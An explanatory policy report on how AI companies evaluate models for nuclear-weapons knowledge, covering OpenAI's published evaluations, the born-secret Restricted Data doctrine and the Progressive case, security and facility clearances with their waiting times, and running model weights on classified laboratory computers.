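# Security clearances and classified information between AI companies and nuclear weapons laboratories

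## What an AI company can test without access to secrets

AI developers want to know whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but much of the knowledge needed to judge this is secret under US law. The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons programme, holds that knowledge together with its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They may generally share it only with people who hold a clearance, the government's permission to see classified information.

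A company whose staff hold no clearances can still learn something about its model's nuclear knowledge. It can write exam questions from textbooks and journals, hire people with relevant professional experience to question the model, and check that the model refuses requests it should refuse. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published results from tests of this kind and described their limits. Testing beyond those limits is difficult for both scientific and legal reasons. US law can treat a test question, an answer key or a model's reply as classified even if nobody has leaked anything.

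### OpenAI's unclassified tests

The fullest account is in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document published with the o1 model. OpenAI ran three nuclear and radiological evaluations. For the first, it recruited nine specialists screened for industry and government experience. They studied the company's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), took a 20-question quiz on them, and then held free-form conversations with a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. Of the 42 conversations, 32 had a final rating of Low and 10 of Medium. Four of the conversations were first rated High, then lowered after other specialists reviewed them. The release version refused every prompt behind a Medium or High rating, and OpenAI rated it Low overall.

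The other two evaluations were multiple-choice sets written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT with a Berkeley doctorate in nuclear engineering. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, weighted towards topics that matter for nonproliferation. The release version of o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by 20% on this set. The second has 87 harder questions, meant to require expert and tacit knowledge, and o1 scored 70%. It leans towards radiological topics such as stolen medical sources and sabotage. OpenAI says this set covers nine topics but lists ten, and only two of those (uranium enrichment and improvised nuclear devices) clearly fall within subjects that the law keeps secret.

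OpenAI concluded that the release version of o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. But it had used no classified information or Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets) in its evaluation, which it said "limits our ability to assess certain steps in the weapons development process". A comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement. The nuclear results are also hard to interpret because OpenAI reported human expert scores for several of its biology tests but no human scores for the two nuclear test sets. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a good student or an experienced specialist would score 70%.

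OpenAI continued the tests into early 2025. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that researches questions on the web, kept both question sets but no longer listed the expert conversations. The agent scored 74% on the harder set. Its score on the larger set, 77%, appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published two days later. OpenAI repeated its caveat about classified information in both documents and added that there are physical barriers, since governments tightly control fissile material and the plants that produce it are expensive and hard to hide. These barriers are a good reason to worry less about a small group with a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to worry less about a government that already has material and is short of know-how.

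In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, and moved nuclear and radiological risk from its "Tracked Categories" to a looser list of "Research Categories". Tracked Categories get the closest monitoring and must meet five criteria, one of which is that the capability can be measured. OpenAI's stated reason for the move was that weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It did not rate the danger as small. It expected nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, said it would put them first in its research, and planned to consult US national security officials on how to assess them.

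The move affects what the public can read. OpenAI promises to publish capability evaluations for each Tracked Category with each major release. For a Research Category, it promises work on threat models and measurement, with public summaries where feasible. It also says it still tests how well its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, but a refusal test doesn't show what a model knows, only whether it declines to answer.

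The later documents fit this pattern. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the revised policy, reports an assessment against three Tracked Categories, none of them nuclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, repeats the reasoning about classified context almost word for word. It sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities into three tiers, but it describes the upper two in terms of biological and chemical threats and sets no threshold for nuclear ones. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists seven points, starting with cyber capability, and does not mention nuclear weapons. An omission from a summary is weak evidence that testing stopped, but the 2025 scores belong to models far less capable than Astra.

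Other developers have published less that a reader could check. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities." Instead of testing, the company relies on the physical-barriers argument, citing the strength of existing nonproliferation regimes, and rates the risk from its models as generally low. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Its model card for Llama 4, published two months later, includes the word "nuclear" in a heading, but the text below it describes tests for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) does include a qualitative nuclear finding. The model could produce detailed technical knowledge in the biological, radiological and nuclear domains, but no Gemini model consistently or completely got a user through the key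 bottleneck stages.

### Why open questions fall short

Google refers to bottleneck stages, but it is unclear how anyone without access to the secret record could know which stages of a nuclear weapons project are the bottlenecks. The biology half of the o1 card offers a good model. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to write troubleshooting questions intended to cover what only people who had tried a given protocol would know. Experts took the test, and their consensus score of 80% became the baseline. A nuclear counterpart would need people who have designed weapons or produced the material, and those people must keep what they know secret. Anyone writing an open test has to guess where a real project would get stuck from the published literature, which has the least detail on those points.

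The same literature is also partly wrong. Journalists, historians, hobbyists and retired officials have written about nuclear weapons for eighty years, and their accounts contain guesses, honest mistakes and possibly some deliberate falsehoods. An outsider can use ordinary physics to identify some of the false claims, but not all of them. An answer key based on open sources therefore measures agreement with those sources, so it rewards a model for repeating a well-established error and penalizes one that works out the correct answer.

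Free-form conversations don't need a fixed answer key, but grading them raises the same problem. If a model proposes something that no published source contains, a grader who has never held a clearance can say only that it sounds plausible. One who once worked at a weapons laboratory may know whether it is right but would not be allowed to tell the company. This makes it hard to interpret the four conversations in the o1 tests whose ratings fell from High to Medium or Low. The reviewers may have corrected ratings that were too high, or the first ratings may have been closer to correct, and nobody can tell which from unclassified evidence.

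The open tests are still useful. They show the trend from one model to the next, and they cover theft and sabotage reasonably well because secrecy matters less there. They can also rule out some risks, since a model that fails undergraduate nuclear engineering is not going to design a weapon. But once models score in the seventies on questions meant for experts, the tests can no longer rule out much, and they could never confirm that a model has a dangerous capability. The obvious remedy is for cleared experts to do the testing. A company that instead tries to improve its own tests by going deeper into the subject runs into legal restrictions.

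### Secrets that nobody leaked

Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data (roughly, information about nuclear weapons design and the production of nuclear material) is secret even if no official has decided to classify it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as "all data" on those subjects except data the government has declassified. The definition makes no exception for someone who works something out alone from library books.

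Read literally, then, the statute means that a test author could create Restricted Data without access to classified information, for example by combining published facts into a correct account of an unpublished step. In a multiple-choice question, the only secret might be which option is marked correct. A model's reply could also be Restricted Data, as could the company's log of it. The company would have no reliable way of knowing, because the official guides to which nuclear facts are secret are largely secret themselves.

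The Department of Energy's classification rules (10 CFR Part 1045) narrow the problem somewhat. Under the rules as issued in 1997, basic science, including physics, chemistry and mathematics, is presumed unclassified, as is most civilian power reactor technology. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are presumed classified. Officials deciding a particular case also consider how widely known the information already is. By these standards, most of a 222-question set on nuclear engineering looks unclassified. Questions about enrichment technology and improvised devices are closer to what is presumed classified, although they may draw entirely on published sources.

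The same rules explicitly assert that the Department may classify information that private persons produce without any government contract. The only widely known public use of this power came in June 2001, when the Department announced in the Federal Register that parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium, were privately generated Restricted Data. The company was working with American partners and had strong commercial reasons to cooperate, and nobody tested the power in court.

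Livermore had shown much earlier why the government thinks it needs this power. In 1964 the laboratory hired young physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons work, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only published sources. The exercise became known as the Nth Country Experiment because it was meant to test how hard it would be for the next country to do the same. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined when Pipkorn left. When they needed the result of a physical experiment, they described the experiment in writing, and laboratory staff with access to secret data told them what result it would have given. By 1967 they had a design that Livermore's weapons scientists considered credible. The laboratory's summary report was classified, and the version the government released decades later is heavily redacted.

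In that experiment, people with no weapons experience reached a credible design by reading and reasoning over open literature, which is what a language model does. The government treated the design as secret even though its sources were public. The physicists could not tell whether their design would work, and by their later accounts they waited some time before a colleague told them. Sceptics can fairly object that they were also given correct experimental results, which no outsider would have. An AI company that tests alone has neither those results nor anyone to tell it whether a design would work.

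### The Progressive case

The only serious court fight over born-secret information began when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article it planned to print in 1979. For the article, Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The magazine intended it as an argument against nuclear secrecy. The Department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued to stop publication.

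In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive*. American courts almost never forbid publication in advance, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had declined to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical and because Congress had expressly authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building the weapon, but thought it could help another country build one sooner. He weighed the injury to the First Amendment from wrongly blocking the article against the risk that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

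A researcher working for the defence found relevant reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because officials had declassified them by mistake, but Warren kept the injunction in place. The appeals court heard argument in September. Days later, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur historian, that covered much of the same material as the article. The government then dropped the case, which ended the injunction, and the magazine published the article. Because the appeals court never ruled on the merits, one trial judge's preliminary order is nearly all the case law there is.

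The constitutional objections to the born-secret doctrine are serious. The doctrine makes an idea secret as soon as someone has it, which gives that person no notice because they cannot look up what is forbidden. Read literally, the definition also covers a great deal of harmless material and lets officials decide after the fact, often without giving reasons, what to tolerate. Defendants also have trouble contesting the charge. In the *Progressive* case, the defence lawyers needed clearances to see part of the government's evidence, and could not discuss it with the editors they represented. Many lawyers therefore doubt that the doctrine would survive full review, at least where someone has combined public facts and wants to take part in a political argument.

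In the government's favour, a workable design is dangerous wherever it came from, and no court can undo its release. Congress plainly had private discovery in mind, since the act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing special nuclear material to report it to the government unless a patent application already describes it. The act's criminal sections are narrower than its definition of Restricted Data. A person with no official connection to the government commits the main disclosure offence only by communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the data will be used in that way. Warren relied on this requirement when he rejected the complaint that the law was too vague. In the decades since, the government has not pursued every student paper and hobbyist website, which probably reflects both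 restraint and a wish to avoid having the doctrine tested.

It is unclear how any of this applies to language models. No court has decided, or even heard argument on, whether machine-generated text can be Restricted Data, though the word "data" seems broad enough to include it. It is also unclear who would be communicating the secret when a model answers a user's question. It could be the user, the company or, on some views, nobody with a state of mind that the statute covers. The First Amendment question is also unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If other courts agreed, a company defending its model's replies would lose the strongest argument that *The Progressive* had.

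The disclosure section might also apply to the AI model itself. It covers any "document, writing, sketch, photograph, plan, model, instrument, appliance, note, or information" that incorporates Restricted Data. By "model" Congress meant a physical model, but an AI model would still count as "information". If a system can reliably produce a secret fact, a prosecutor could argue that its weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, incorporate that fact. A defence lawyer could answer that being able to derive a fact is different from containing it, just as a physics graduate is different from a bomb design. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has tested either.

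The state-of-mind requirement also gives companies an incentive not to test their models, because a worrying reply would give them reason to think the model was giving away weapons data. A company that never tested could honestly say it had no such reason. This is an inference from the wording of the statute, and the government seems unlikely to want to punish a developer for testing. Still, a cautious lawyer could well advise the company to keep its questions shallow, or to leave the most probing ones to the government.

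### Former weapons scientists

Some retired weapons designers from Los Alamos and Livermore work as consultants, but they must still keep classified information from an AI company that isn't authorised to receive it. The standard nondisclosure agreement for classified information binds the signer for life unless the government grants a written release, and a signer who is unsure whether a fact is classified must ask an authorised official before disclosing it. The Atomic Energy Act also makes it a separate offence for current and former government employees, contractors and contractors' staff to knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, even if they don't intend to injure the country. Since this offence covers the staff of any federal agency's contractors, it could on its face apply to employees of AI companies that sell to the government.

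Former staff also have to submit writing on sensitive subjects for review before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without the review he had agreed to, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim in that case that the book contained anything classified. William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in March 2015 that Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, had submitted a memoir for review and received demands to cut about a tenth of the text. Ford maintained that the material was already public, made few changes and published.

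His complaint misses that the reviewers were worried about confirmation. When a retired designer repeats a claim from a magazine, readers learn that a person in a position to know thinks it worth repeating. The problem dates back to at least 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department's predecessor, made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue with an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. Bethe had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, and by the publisher's account the disputed passages contained nothing new.

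When a former weapons designer writes a test question for an AI company, the question shows uncleared readers what the designer thinks is important, and the answer key shows them what is true. A classification reviewer, the official who decides whether a document is secret, could approve the question for release. But an approved question is one whose answer is safe to share, so it is probably not one of those the company most needed to ask. The company could instead turn to a university author like Hecla, who works from the open record and is much freer to write.

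The company also cannot send its finished test to the Department of Energy and ask which answers are wrong. Under the "no comment" policy in Part 1045, people with authorised access may not confirm or expand upon the accuracy or classification status of classified information that has appeared in public. An unauthorised disclosure does not by itself declassify information, so a fact can be in a library for years and still be Restricted Data. The policy exists because several conflicting accounts of a secret usually circulate at once, and a foreign reader does not know which to trust. An official who corrected the false ones would reveal the true one by elimination, so officials may not comment on any of them. The same rule applies to the company's answer key unless the government agrees to review it under classified conditions, with people at the company who are cleared to hear the reply.

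## How company staff and premises get cleared

A company that wants officials to tell it which answers in its test are wrong needs someone who may lawfully hear the reply. The government usually has to clear both the employee and the company. The company's approval, called a facility clearance, is a finding that it may take part in classified work. The request for either clearance must come from the government or from a contractor already doing classified work, so a company can't start the process just because it is worried about its model.

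### Clearing a person

The Department of Energy issues two personnel clearances, Q and L, and Q gives wider access to Restricted Data. It has published the steps for clearing people who work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department that runs the nuclear weapons programme, or for NNSA contractors. The description still names an investigations bureau that the government dissolved in 2019, but its outline of the process is still accurate.

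An applicant must be a US citizen, at least 18 years old, and sponsored. USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide from a firm that advises government contractors, states that individuals cannot apply on their own and that a federal agency or approved contractor has to sponsor them for a particular job. In the Department of Energy's system, the applicant can't even open the form until a site security office sends an invitation. Sponsorship is required because a clearance is a decision about a job as well as a person. The sponsor states which secrets the work requires, and the government decides whether to trust the person with them. Executive Order 12968, which governs clearances across the executive branch, also requires agencies to clear no more people than their work needs. A safety researcher at an AI company therefore can't apply for a clearance just in case it proves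 useful.

The employer does the first checks on an applicant under DEAR 952.204-2, a security clause that the Department puts into contracts involving classified work. Fermilab's *DEAR 952.204-2 Security Requirements* (2024) reproduces the current wording from the physics laboratory's contract. The employer must verify the applicant's education, contact references and the last three years' employers, run a credit check and, where the law allows, ask the local police. It must also test for illegal drugs, including marijuana, even in states that permit it, such as California. Cleared staff remain subject to random drug tests.

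The applicant then gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, which asks about homes, jobs, education, arrests, foreign contacts, finances, drugs and alcohol. Investigators from the FBI or the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's background checks, check the applicant's records. For the higher clearance, they may also interview the applicant, neighbours and colleagues. Time spent living or working abroad slows the investigation.

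An NNSA office decides whether to grant a clearance, using government-wide guidelines. Neither bankruptcy nor psychiatric treatment automatically disqualifies an applicant. If the office can't resolve serious doubts about an applicant, it sends a letter listing them, and the applicant has 20 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge. The applicant bears the burden of proof, and either side may appeal. Refusals are rare, at least on the Defense side. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a March 2026 statement by the head of the Defense office that hears contractors' cases that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

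Successful applicants attend a security briefing and sign the lifelong nondisclosure agreement. Even then, they may see only the classified information that an assigned task requires, a restriction called need-to-know. Under the DEAR clause, a company may hire someone still waiting for a clearance, and may place that person in the post if the local security office approves. The company can't show them anything classified while they wait. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph.

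The checks continue for as long as the clearance does. The Department of Energy used to reinvestigate people on a fixed cycle. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated searches of official records raise alerts, and it reinvestigates only when an alert or a self-report leaves a question open. Cleared staff must report certain life events and any approach from someone seeking secrets. The Department must end a clearance within two days of hearing that the holder no longer needs access, so employees can lose their clearances when their company's contract lapses. It also normally withdraws a clearance during an absence of 90 days or more.

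### How long it takes

Official waiting times differ in which people they cover and how they are calculated. Until this year, most covered only the fastest 90% of cases, a measure Congress chose in 2004. The figures for the Department of Energy's own contractors are closest to an AI company's situation, and they appear in slides attached to the March 2026 minutes. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers, reports DCSA's numbers for companies that work for the Pentagon. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency group that leads vetting reform, covers the whole executive branch.

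| Who was waiting | Cases counted | Top Secret level | Secret level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy contractors, monthly figures for 2025 | Fastest 90% | 153 and 187 days in two of the months | 93 to 110 days | Information Security Oversight Office |
| Defense contractors, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Defense contractors, latest figures (2026) | All | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
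| Executive branch, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days | Performance Accountability Council |

A Q clearance requires the same investigation as Top Secret, and an L the same as Secret. An AI company seeking a Q clearance for an employee can therefore expect to wait five or six months, or longer if the case is complicated. The wait was shorter in early 2023, when ClearanceJobs reported 109 days for the Energy Department's initial Top Secret cases. Most of the Department's contractors need the higher level. In the last quarter of 2025, the Department reported 2,741 initial decisions at the Top Secret level and 410 at the Secret level.

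The government aims to process Top Secret cases in 75 days and Secret cases in 40, but progress towards these targets may not last. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the number of open DCSA investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June. Part of the increase came from following up alerts on people who already hold clearances.

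All of these numbers call for some caution because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found inaccurate and incomplete figures among the statistics that officials use to oversee clearances. Official processing times also leave out the days an applicant spends filling out the form, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, an article on the recruiting site ClearedJobs.Net.

### Clearing the company

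The main rulebook for companies is 32 CFR Part 117, known as the NISPOM after the manual it replaced. Several agencies enforce it, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, and it has a supplement on Restricted Data. The Department of Energy adds its own orders, mainly 472.2 on personnel security and 470.4B on its overall security programme, and binds contractors to them through a clause in the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (DEAR).

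A company, like a person, needs a sponsor, either an agency with a classified contract to award or a cleared contractor that wants it as a subcontractor. It must be organised under US law and have a record of obeying the law. It must also name a senior manager who answers for security, a facility security officer who runs the programme day to day, and an official responsible for insider threats. The government has to clear all three, along with the chair of the board, to the level of the facility clearance. Other directors and executives can stay uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. An AI company can therefore exclude a foreign founder or director in one of these roles instead of replacing them.

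A facility clearance alone does not allow a company to keep classified material in its own building. Many cleared companies keep none, and their staff do classified work at a government site. For an AI company whose only classified work is testing its models on nuclear topics, this is by far the cheapest arrangement, because the weapons laboratories already have the rooms, guards and safes.

A company that wants its own room has to build it to a government standard and then wait for approval. Rooms for intelligence material take the longest. Industry representatives complained at the March 2026 meeting that a backlog at one accrediting organisation had stretched approvals to between 12 and 18 months. Jeff Spinnanger, an official of the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name for itself), said there that premises and computers are approved one after the other, which can take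 a year or more in total. For contracts involving compartmented intelligence, he thought 48 months was a reasonable estimate, counted from when the government has defined what it needs. The Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Transcript* (2026) records him calling this "not acceptable by any measure". His figures were spoken estimates about defence and intelligence work, and Restricted Data held at a laboratory need not involve either delay.

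### Foreign owners and investors

Before the government clears a company, it checks whether a foreign interest could use its stake in the company to gain access to classified information or interfere with the work. Officials call this risk foreign ownership, control or influence, or FOCI. The company fills out a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, on matters such as foreign shareholders, foreign citizens in senior posts, foreign debts and income, and agreements with foreign persons.

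The remedy depends on how much power the foreign interest has. If an investor has no right to appoint a director, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. If the investor has a board seat but no control, the company needs a formal security control agreement. If the investor effectively controls the company, stricter arrangements are required, up to a proxy agreement under which cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. Restricted Data is in the most protected group of secrets, so a foreign-controlled company whose owner keeps some say generally needs an extra finding that giving it access to that data serves the national interest. Congress has exempted certain companies with owners in close allied countries from this requirement since October 2020.

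Large AI developers have raised a lot of money abroad. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, have invested in OpenAI, and Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These are minority stakes, the kind the lighter remedies are meant for, and there is no obvious reason they should bar either company. The paperwork is a bigger nuisance, because the DEAR clause requires immediate written notice of any change that would alter an answer on the form, and each large funding round could require a new notice. Industry representatives at the March meeting said the question about foreign agreements on the recently expanded form took months of internal coordination to answer. A company with customers and data centre partners in dozens of countries would presumably find it harder still. The government does not publish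 completed forms, so outsiders can't see how it has judged any AI company's investors.

If the Department of Energy decides that a change poses an undue risk to national defence and security, it considers the company's proposals for reducing the risk. If these fail, it can end the contract.

### How Energy and Defense recognise each other's clearances

Someone whose current job uses an active clearance from another agency can get a Department of Energy clearance of equal or lower level without a new investigation. The Department checks that the old investigation was thorough enough, then grants its own authorisation. The employer can also skip its background review. Someone with a Top Secret clearance from the Pentagon therefore already meets most of the requirements for a Q clearance, but still needs a sponsor with Department of Energy work that requires one.

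A company's existing clearance can also carry over. The DEAR clause requires contractors to demand an existing Defense or Energy facility clearance from any subcontractor whose staff need Energy clearances. A subcontractor without one must submit the foreign-interest form and pass that review before it can receive the contract. An AI company that already holds a facility clearance for Pentagon work would therefore have little left to do if Los Alamos wanted to hire it.

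### What AI companies have disclosed

Part 117 forbids companies from using a facility clearance for advertising, but it lets them say in a job notice that the job requires a personal clearance. That may be why so much of the public evidence is on recruitment pages.

The most informative job notice is OpenAI's undated *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, which seeks a security officer to help build "a world-class industrial security program" in Washington, San Francisco and elsewhere. The officer would help construct secure premises and get them accredited, handle staff clearances and insider-threat monitoring, and deal with government inspectors. Applicants need five years' experience, expert knowledge of Part 117, and an active Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence and a full-scope polygraph. The pay is $182,700 to $247,500 plus equity.

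The notice shows that OpenAI was preparing for classified work in more than one city. But it describes the customers as defence and intelligence agencies, and it cites the intelligence agencies' own standard for secure rooms. It mentions neither the Department of Energy nor Q clearances. It is also only evidence of OpenAI's plans, which may have been well ahead of what the government had approved.

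OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that staff of the Energy Department's three weapons laboratories would use an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The company said that OpenAI researchers with clearances would support the laboratories' nuclear security work through "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety. It did not say how many researchers would do this or which clearances they held. Reviewing proposed uses might require access to Restricted Data. If the laboratory instead described each project in unclassified terms, a Pentagon clearance, or none, would be enough.

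Other developers have said less about their staff than about their customers. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them and that only people in classified environments had access. It didn't say who supports those installations. In July 2025, xAI offered government customers help from cleared engineers. Google has sold to the government through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, since 2022, and regularly advertises jobs there that require a Top Secret clearance. None of these statements concerns Department of Energy clearances.

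It is not publicly known how many employees at each company hold a Q clearance, the number that matters most for nuclear testing. Some companies could have none. It is also not publicly known which developers have a facility clearance that covers Restricted Data, or whether any has its own room for storing a classified test result.

### Whether clearances are the bottleneck

People who want AI experts in classified work often call clearances a bottleneck. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI report on how the government could bring in outside specialists during a crisis, makes this case. It puts the wait at several months for a Secret clearance and six months to more than a year for Top Secret with compartmented access. It also notes that the citizenship rule excludes a significant share of AI experts in America, and that drug rules may deter others, particularly in Silicon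 Valley.

The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where leading AI researchers study and work, found that in 2022 about 38% of those at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A foreign degree does not imply foreign citizenship, and naturalised Americans can hold clearances, though investigators will look closely at their relatives abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Part 117 allows a few non-citizens with rare skills limited access to classified information, but not to Restricted Data.

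How much the citizenship requirement limits a company depends on how many cleared people it needs. A crisis response might need hundreds. For nuclear testing, the laboratories supply the weapons knowledge and already employ thousands of people with Q clearances, so a company may need only a few who can explain the model, hear the results and turn them into decisions. Any large developer can find that many citizens. The difficulty comes later, if the engineer best placed to fix a problem is a foreign citizen and the cleared colleague is not allowed to explain it.

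The wait for a clearance is a serious obstacle for a company with no cleared staff, but a minor one for a company that always has a few applications pending. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. An employee who had applied for a Q clearance the day o1 came out, and waited the 153 to 187 days in the Energy figures, would have received it in May or June, after both releases. Because a clearance belongs to a person and isn't tied to a model, the same employee would have been ready for every later release.

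However, a company needs a sponsor before its staff can join the queue, and it can't get one through planning or money if the government isn't interested. For nuclear work, sponsorship seems to be a tighter constraint than the queue. A company that has a contract but no cleared staff can expect to solve that problem within a year, but it can't begin the process without a contract.

### Proposals for speed, and the case against haste

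The Institute for Law & AI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear outside experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with job protection like that of military reservists. The institute suggests four places to house the corps, including the Department of Energy. For nuclear questions, experts could get cleared before any company had a contract, because the government would sponsor them. Members would still face conflict-of-interest rules, which are awkward for people who hold shares in their employer. The institute also recommends faster clearance for AI specialists in a crisis, more investigators, wider use of interim clearances, and shorter look-back periods for past drug use.

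Officials are also trying to speed up clearances, though not for AI companies in particular. By 2028, DCSA plans to sort cases by risk, give the staff who decide them better software, and make video interviews the default. Spinnanger wants approvals for premises and computers to run at the same time. In December 2024, Congress set up a pilot scheme in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It lets small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own.

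Counterintelligence officers have reasons to resist haste. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the wartime British team, was responsible for the worst leak in the history of Los Alamos, passing details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Americans had accepted British assurances about him instead of vetting him themselves. Production targets can also weaken vetting. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private firm doing background investigations, of submitting at least 665,000 of them without the quality review its contract required, to bring in revenue. The firm settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it.

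AI companies are also attractive targets for espionage. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. An AI researcher with a Q clearance could have access to both valuable model weights and nuclear secrets, which would give a foreign intelligence service two reasons to recruit them.

Advocates of faster clearance can cite the 98% approval rate as evidence that months of waiting screen out almost nobody. Defenders of the present system can reply that people with something to hide don't apply, and that a single spy like Klaus Fuchs does more harm than delaying a great many engineers.

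The dispute is easier to settle where cases are delayed only by a backlog. According to ClearanceJobs, the average Top Secret case for Defense contractors now takes 97 days to investigate and another 126 to decide. Some of the decision time is spent resolving real doubts, but a DCSA official told the March meeting that thousands of cases had piled up at that stage, and that her agency was working to quickly close those with no issues left to resolve. Hiring more people to decide such cases would save weeks without skipping any checks. Interim clearances, by contrast, let people in before the investigation is complete. They would help least with nuclear secrets, because an interim Secret clearance does not ordinarily give access to Restricted Data.

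## Classified computers on which models and weapons data can meet

A cleared weapons scientist can't test a model through an ordinary chatbot account. Whatever the scientist types goes to the company's servers, which have no government approval to hold classified information, and uncleared engineers may be able to read it. Switching off the company's logs doesn't help, because sending the text is already a disclosure. Both the scientist's question and the model's reply can be classified, even if the reply draws only on public information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), recalls that in 1976 the government classified a nuclear weapon design that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had based on public information.

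The model therefore has to run where the classified data is kept. This is possible because a language model is a set of files, and a copy can run on any large enough computer with suitable chips, without a connection to its developer.

### One session, from delivery to review

Neither NNSA nor any AI company has published a full account of a test session. The steps below combine separate descriptions from officials, reporters and the laboratories' user manuals, and a particular test may have differed.

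The first step is to copy the model onto the classified computer. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 report by Joshua Keating, describes one delivery. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that contained the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model. The weights were a valuable trade secret, and a thief could have used them to run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. Nothing suggests that they were also a government secret.

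Files can also cross electronically. Livermore Computing, the computer centre at Lawrence Livermore, has a one-way link from its unclassified machines to its classified ones. Such links usually have a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can flow back. According to Livermore Computing's *Quick Start Guide*, a file is normally ready on the classified side after about ten minutes. It isn't public whether anyone has sent a commercial AI model this way. In a national security memorandum, the White House (2024) told NNSA to set up the "technical and legal tooling" for moving companies' models into its test facilities quickly and securely, which suggests that no routine method existed then.

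Once the model is installed, a tester logs in to the classified network, types a question and reads the answer. The model doesn't learn from the exchange, since its weights stay the same while it answers. The transcript contains the secrets and stays on the classified machine. In its classified cloud, Amazon keeps no copy of customers' queries and shares none with the model's developer, according to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Testers working there would therefore have to save the transcript themselves.

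Testers may also change the model through fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out abilities not apparent in the original version. The White House memorandum called for tests of models as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. If testers fine-tuned a model on classified documents, the model could later reproduce their contents, a problem the memorandum warns of as "data spillage". The fine-tuned model would have to stay on the classified computers, even though the copy that arrived was unclassified.

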